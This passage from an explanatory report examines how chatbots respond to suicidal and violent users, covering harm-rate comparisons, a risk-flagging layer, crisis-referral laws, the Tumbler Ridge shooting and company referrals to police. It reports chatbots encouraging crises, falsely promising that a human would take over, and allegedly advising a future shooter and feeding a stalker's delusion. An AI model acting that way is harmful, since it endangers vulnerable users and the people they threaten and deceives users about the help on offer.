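| Character.AI, "best friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 | 85% |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 17% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with five or more harmful behaviors in 10% of conversations. When the user had a suicide plan, the companion apps and Grok became more harmful, while GPT-5.5 became safer.

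Recognizing the danger did not ensure a safe response. Grok recognized it in 85% of conversations but was still among the most harmful chatbots. The companion apps often responded warmly but rarely referred users to crisis services, with referral coverage of 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. Better detection would do little to fix an app that already recognizes a crisis and then encourages it.

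The exact counts should be treated with some caution. Six experts checked the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but a model made by OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5.5, did the counting. Favoritism can't explain the overall ranking, because a competitor's chatbot scored even better. The judging model may also have reacted more strongly to the explicit language in the planning conversations, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5 improved.

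Ending the conversation would probably be safer than continuing it if the app behaves like those at the top of the table, but would more likely do harm if it behaves like those at the bottom. The comparison also assumes that the user stops when the chatbot does, but someone turned away by a careful chatbot can open a less careful one within a minute.

Stopping also doesn't have to be all or nothing. A chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information or to help with a farewell message and still stay in the conversation. One of the newer lawsuits described by The San Francisco Focal, over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped the boy to schedule posts that would appear after his death. Refusing that request would have been right whichever side one takes on ending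 the conversation. (Ending a chat about violence, the subject of the next section, involves the safety of other people as well.)

### A safety layer that changes the reply

If the chatbot does continue, it should at least reply more carefully once it has detected a risk. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system for this built by Sword Health, the company most of them work for. It works in three steps:

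- A small model reads each message together with the earlier conversation and flags possible self-harm or harm to others.
- A second, slower model checks the flag, for example to rule out a figure of speech or an account of something long past.
- If the second model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for its reply, based on clinical guidelines for assessing risk and planning for safety.

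The researchers generated conversations between simulated patients and two chatbots. Each conversation ran identically until the system confirmed a risk, then split into two versions, one with the instructions and one without. Five licensed psychologists rated the replies without knowing that they were comparing two systems.

With the instructions, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 63% to 88% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download. The psychologists saw no loss of warmth or connection. Because the two versions were the same up to the flag, the instructions very likely caused the improvement. This suggests a company can make a chatbot's replies much safer without retraining it.

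The system was weaker on speed. In 55% of 264 unsafe conversations, it raised its first flag at the same message as the psychologists. It was one message late in 14%, two or more late in 21%, and early in 2%. It never flagged the remaining 8%. Psychologists often disagreed with each other about the right moment, so a delay of one message may mean little, but a delay of two can matter if the chatbot is giving bad advice.

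The system also wrongly flagged 15% of the safe conversations. If 0.15% of conversations were real emergencies, only 0.9% of its flags would be correct, or about one in 110. The share of false flags would be lower in a general chatbot, because the safe test conversations were about mental health and so were easy to confuse with the unsafe ones. Even so, the system would be a poor basis for sending police. It is much better suited to changing a reply, where a mistake usually means the chatbot asks an unnecessary question. The study did not measure how annoying or upsetting those questions would be in safe conversations.

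All of the patients were simulated, so we still don't know whether better replies lead more people to call someone or to stay safe until morning. A randomized trial could test this by giving every user a hotline number and adding a carefully designed conversation for half of them. Clinicians would need to monitor the trial closely.

### What the laws require

Laws on companion chatbots mostly require a referral. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Companies must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue.

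New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. The chatbots must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027.

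None of these four laws requires a human to respond. Nepal and colleagues add that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when the user refuses a referral. All 17 chatbots in their test did what such laws require in nearly every first reply, including the chatbots that dropped the subject one message later. California's annual count will have the same weakness, because it will show how many referrals chatbots made but not how many people got help.

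The laws could still improve the worst products, since a companion app that almost never refers anyone would have to change. The test by Liao and colleagues used simulated users in Singapore, so it doesn't show whether the same apps comply with the law in California.

China's internet regulator proposed a much stronger rule in December 2025. The draft would require a human to take over, as the chatbot promised in the Shamblin chat, when a user explicitly talks of suicide or self-harm. The company would also have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

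The duty would also be very hard to carry out for every user who mentions suicide. A million people a week would mean 52 million conversations a year, about 35 times as many as Crisis Text Line had in 2025. A law could limit the duty to people who say they are about to act, but it would then depend heavily on the software that identifies them. Companies might set that software's threshold high, since every flag would cost them money.

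A ban on false claims of human help would be much easier to follow and would require no extra staff. California's law already requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. That arguably covers a chatbot that says a human is taking over and then continues the conversation itself, but an explicit ban would remove the doubt.

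## Tumbler Ridge and the decision to tell police

When a chatbot user may be about to kill someone else, showing a hotline number does little, because the person in danger doesn't see it. The company can tell the police, but first it has to decide how sure it needs to be. OpenAI had to make that decision in June 2025 about a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. It banned the account and did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, shot and killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself.

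### What OpenAI has confirmed and what others report

The ban became public ten days after the shooting, in reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Most of what OpenAI has confirmed comes from a letter that Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, then sent to Canada's AI minister. According to CP24, O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers considered referring it to law enforcement but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. The user later got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after police named her.

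What the reviewers read is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the posts described scenarios of gun violence and alarmed staff. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed the account, and some urged the company to tell police. The letter, as CP24 describes it, confirms the decision but doesn't mention a debate.

More serious claims followed in November. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as writing "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) says the alleged conversations took place in the months before the attack and included graphic violent fantasies. If that timing is right, at least some of them probably took place after the ban, on the account OpenAI had not found.

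The official record is thin so far. Media outlets went to court and obtained hundreds of pages of documents in August, but *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes them as heavily redacted. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has said that police hold the ChatGPT transcripts and that some kind of public inquiry should eventually reveal their contents. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the posts of June 2025 should have met even the old threshold.

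The lawsuits haven't settled that question either. Families of victims filed seven suits in a federal court in California, and school staff and students added 30 in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Both groups accuse OpenAI of negligence for not telling police. In its motions to dismiss, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days later, the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

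### A delay that faster review would not have shortened

At least 225 days passed between the ban and the attack. OpenAI has not said how long the flag waited for a reviewer, but a week would have been only 3% of that time. The delay came from the threshold for telling police, so more reviewers would have reached the same decision only a little sooner.

A test of imminence makes sense for an emergency call, where a dispatcher has to decide whether to send a car immediately, but it works badly for a danger that builds over months. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of attacking people within the next year, spread evenly over the days. The chance of an attack on any given day is about one in 7,100. If the company treats a danger as imminent only when the daily chance reaches 1%, this user falls far below the threshold, although one in 20 such users will attack. A user who stayed at the 1% threshold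 every day would have a 97% chance of attacking within the year.

The danger a person poses probably rises as they obtain a weapon or settle on a date, which would be a good reason to wait for clearer signs before telling police. But waiting works only if somebody keeps watching, and OpenAI closed the account in which those signs might have appeared.

Hospitals have separate warnings for sudden and gradual dangers. A company could likewise ask police for an immediate visit in one case and an interview within a week in another. OpenAI's threshold in 2025 seems to have allowed only for the immediate visit.

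A referral might have been more useful to the police than it seemed to OpenAI. Local officers already knew of other worrying behavior by the shooter, according to Mother Jones (2026). OpenAI and the police each had evidence the other lacked, unlike the people who passed on the Kenwood alert.

Suppose the odds that a given young person will carry out a mass shooting are 1 to 100,000. If the flagged posts are 200 times as likely to come from a future attacker as from anyone else, the odds rise to 1 to 500, or 0.2%. If the behavior police knew about is also 20 times as likely in a future attacker, the odds rise to 1 to 25, or 3.8%. This assumes the two signals are independent. A fascination with guns could produce both, so the true figure would be lower.

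Even 3.8% is much too low to justify locking anyone up, but it is high enough for officers to visit and ask about guns in the home. Nobody knows whether a visit would have prevented the attack, and the police had not prevented it with the information they already had.

### What a ban does to the danger

A ban stops the chatbot from making things worse on that account, which is a good reason to impose one. But it doesn't change what the person wants to do, and it leaves them free to open another account, switch to another chatbot or plan offline. They may also write more carefully after being banned.

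Keeping the account open just to watch the user would be hard to defend if ChatGPT went on helping them. The company could limit ChatGPT to safe replies while it investigated, but a user who noticed would probably leave. When the company bans a user, reviewers should therefore ask how dangerous that person might become over the following months, because the company probably won't get another chance to assess them.

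A stalking victim's lawsuit in California describes a different failure. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI flagged the stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, and a human safety team reviewed it the next day. His chats included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. The suit alleges that OpenAI neither warned any of them nor cut off his access. If that is true, the company had the names of people to warn, which it may not have had for Tumbler Ridge.

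### What hindsight hides

The danger in the shooter's posts looks more obvious now than it was at the time, because readers know about the attack. To put the decision about whether to tell police in context, we would need to see other users' accounts that were not followed by violence, but the public doesn't hear about those.

Suppose OpenAI bans 2,000 accounts a year for similar posts, and one of those users goes on to attack people. Referring all of them would send police to 1,999 people who would never have attacked anyone. If reviewers could narrow the referrals to the 200 most worrying users, and the attacker was among them, police would still visit 199 people who would never have done so. OpenAI has not published the real number of these bans, which could be far higher or lower.

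The same gap makes the reported debate among employees hard to interpret. Those who wanted to call the police may have judged this account unusually well, or they may have recommended reporting dozens of other users who proved harmless. Only a record of their other recommendations would show which is true.

O'Leary's letter said that under the company's new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. But OpenAI made that judgment knowing the account had been linked to eight deaths, so it doesn't show that the new rule is better. To test the rule, OpenAI could give its reviewers several hundred old cases, including this one, with the outcomes hidden, and count how many they would now refer. The rule would be impressive if they picked this case and only ten others, but if they picked 300 others, it would just be a lower threshold, though that might still be the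 right one.

### What OpenAI changed

In the February letter, OpenAI promised better detection of banned users who return, a direct point of contact with Canadian police, and a stronger referral protocol. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, describes the process in more detail:

- Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
- Trained reviewers read it in context, including patterns over time, and dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case.
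- A more thorough investigation rates the overall risk of a small number of cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult ones.
- If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

According to the statement, the criteria are flexible because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. In February, O'Leary described the old test as one of "planning", while the April statement refers to "risk", which is broader. But the word "imminent" is still there, so the new flexibility helps more with vague threats than with slow ones. The statement sets no time limit for any of these steps, whereas OpenAI aims to review alerts to trusted contacts within an hour.

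On October 30, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them.

Ending a chat is easier to defend in the Tumbler Ridge case than when the conversation may be keeping a suicidal user safe. If Follman's account is accurate, these conversations increased the danger, and stopping them early would have been better for everyone.

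Still, an ended chat has the same weakness as a ban, since the user can continue elsewhere. The user can also tell that the system detected something, which may lead some people to stop and others to hide. OpenAI should therefore have a person read the conversation whenever ChatGPT ends one for this reason, instead of waiting for a pattern. A novelist whose murder scene sets off the system would lose a chat and some privacy, which is a real harm but a much smaller one than a visit from the police.

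### Why 200 referrals say so little

OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day, and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, how the total compares with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations they came from.

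Without that information, the number fits a very good system and a very bad one equally well. These two companies are invented:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users planning serious violence | 250 | 4,000 |
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals about a user planning violence | 160 | 20 |
| Precision | 80% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 0.5% |

A rising count would be no easier to interpret. It could mean that more users are dangerous, that detection has improved, that the threshold has dropped, or just that more people use ChatGPT.

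OpenAI is more exact about other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse material in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency government requests for user data. The law requires the child abuse reports, which probably explains part of the difference in volume. The two problems also differ in how common they are and how easily software can recognize them.

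The first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with another every six months. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but no particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of accounts it banned for violence, the share it referred, the time from flag to referral, and what police found. Police may not share what they found, as Facebook learned with its wellness checks, but OpenAI could ask and publish how often it got an answer.

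OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals work. One is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators had only half of the conversation to judge. Referrals should include both sides, because a violent message may mean something different if the chatbot steered the user toward it than if the user volunteered it.

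### Two arrests in Florida

The best-documented referral by OpenAI concerns a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) relays the Palm Beach Post's account. After a breakup in March 2026, the man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend "by the end of this month", and described where he would wait for her and what he would do if she turned him down. He was also sending her threats from numbers generated by an app, along with pictures of guns. She had not reported him, partly because she hoped he would go no further.

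OpenAI alerted the FBI, and two months of chat logs went to the sheriff's office. Detectives matched the logs to the messages the woman had received and arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other charges and received eight years of probation.

The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) adds that the FBI passed on the logs about six days before the arrest. Those six days cover only the last part of the handoff gap, and the published accounts don't date the flag or the referral. Since the logs went back two months, the first threats may have been weeks old when OpenAI acted, which is easily enough time for a man who gives himself until the end of the month to carry out his threat.

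The second case moved faster. On September 26, a woman in Lee County allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them, and the company told law enforcement. By September 30, deputies had arrested her at home without incident, and she faced a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary".

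The Palm Beach case supports referrals more strongly than the Lee County case. In Palm Beach, the police had evidence from outside the chat and a frightened victim, and the case eventually led to a guilty plea. In Lee County, the public evidence consists mainly of two messages to a chatbot. A court will have to decide whether they amount to a criminal threat, and the woman's arrest doesn't show that she would have attacked anyone. She may have been venting, or she may have been days from a shooting, and officers who knew about the gun could hardly have ignored it.

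Both users also named a target and mentioned a weapon. Reports like these would probably have met OpenAI's old threshold too, so the arrests are little help in judging the new criteria. A better test is the harder case of a user who writes about gun violence for weeks without naming anyone.

### Arguments against telling police, and some replies

**Privacy.** Many people write to chatbots as they would in a diary, and monitoring software has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few that matter. Companies already scan for other kinds of abuse, so the greater intrusion is having a person read a conversation, and passing it to the state is more intrusive still. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when it is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Because this covers property damage and harm that isn't imminent, users have to trust the company to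 apply the policy narrowly. Having an outside auditor read a sample of referrals would protect them better.

A referral can lead to a false accusation by turning a joke, a story or an unwanted violent thought into a criminal case. Supporters reply that police can simply talk to the person, but the company doesn't control what police do. A sensible threshold for referral depends heavily on how they respond.

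Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an unneeded conversation with a calm officer, and 100 times as much as an unneeded armed raid followed by a felony charge. By the test of benefit and harm used for interim measures, a referral is worthwhile above these probabilities:

| What police do | If the response always prevents the attack | If it prevents one attack in ten |
|---|---|---|
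| A conversation | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| A raid and a charge | 1% | 9% |

The ratios are guesses, but quite different guesses would still leave a gap between the rows. If a company knew that police would begin with a conversation, it could refer far more people without doing more harm than good. Agreeing with police on how they will first respond may therefore matter more than refining the wording of the threshold.

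People who fear being reported may stop writing about violent thoughts, which removes a chance to notice them or calm them down. 虎嗅网 raises this concern and notes that OpenAI reports threats to others but not self-harm. That distinction should reassure suicidal users, but it doesn't work for someone who is both suicidal and a threat to others. The man in Palm Beach wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend and then himself, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter died by suicide.

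One reply is that a user who stops confiding in the chatbot also stops getting its help with an attack. This is a good answer for determined attackers, but it does little for frightened people who would never hurt anyone and have nobody else to tell. No study cited in the coverage of these cases measures how many users stop confiding. A company could reduce the problem by explaining exactly what it reports, as OpenAI does when it warns adults that it may notify their trusted contact.

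OpenAI's current two referrals a day, spread over many countries, won't overwhelm police, but a much lower threshold for referral could. If OpenAI referred one in a million of its roughly 800 million weekly users each week, police would receive about 10,400 reports a quarter, more than 50 times as many as now. Useless reports could then delay the response to useful ones, as with child abuse tips.

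Some of these reports might be better handled by behavioral threat assessment teams, in which mental health and police professionals judge together whether someone is moving toward violence. Several leaders in the field told Mother Jones that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing. A team can follow a person for months as a danger develops, which neither a patrol officer nor a company that has just closed the account will do. But it would need legal authority to receive private chats, and a small town like Tumbler Ridge may have to share a team with a whole region.

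### What therapists have to do

Psychotherapists faced this problem long before chatbots. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person.

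The duty the court imposed is broader than its common name, "duty to warn," suggests. Depending on the situation, a therapist might warn the victim, call the police or take another reasonable step. The case also shows that telling police can fail to close the handoff gap. Officers received the report, spoke to a calm young man and released him.

A chatbot company is like a therapist in that people tell it things they tell nobody else, but the comparison is otherwise weak. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess them, can ask follow-up questions and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers, though they can search months of exact transcripts, while a therapist has only notes and memory.

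The duty also works best when the victim is identifiable. It would fit the Palm Beach case closely, and the stalking lawsuit even more so. It would have been much harder to apply to Tumbler Ridge if the flagged posts named nobody.

Canadian law has a more useful definition of "imminent." In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist hired by defense lawyers to examine a man in British Columbia learned that the man planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. Canada's Supreme Court allowed disclosure when the danger is clear, serious and imminent, but explained that a threat can be imminent if it creates a sense of urgency, even when the violence may be some time away. This reading would exclude a passing outburst but include a plan without a date. OpenAI could adopt it without changing its published threshold.

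### Proposals for a duty to report

Eby argues that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and wants a national minimum standard for all of them. His government offered to help Ottawa write it into planned online harms legislation. The federal AI minister said in February that "all options are on the table". That is still far from a rule on which conversations reviewers should send to police and how soon.

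In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows companies to give a user's messages to the authorities in a life-threatening emergency, but doesn't require them to. This condition may be one reason companies ask whether a danger is imminent, since a slower one fits the exception less clearly. In September, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). That proposal addresses what a chatbot does, while the complaint about June 2025 is that people at OpenAI knew something and didn't report it.

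With a legal minimum for reporting, companies would compete less on how little they report, and users could read the rule before they typed. But penalizing only missed reports could encourage companies to send everything, as with child abuse tips. A better law would require companies to assess each serious case within a fixed time, record their reasons, and let a regulator inspect both the cases they referred and those they did not. The regulator could then have compared the June 2025 file with thousands of others before February.
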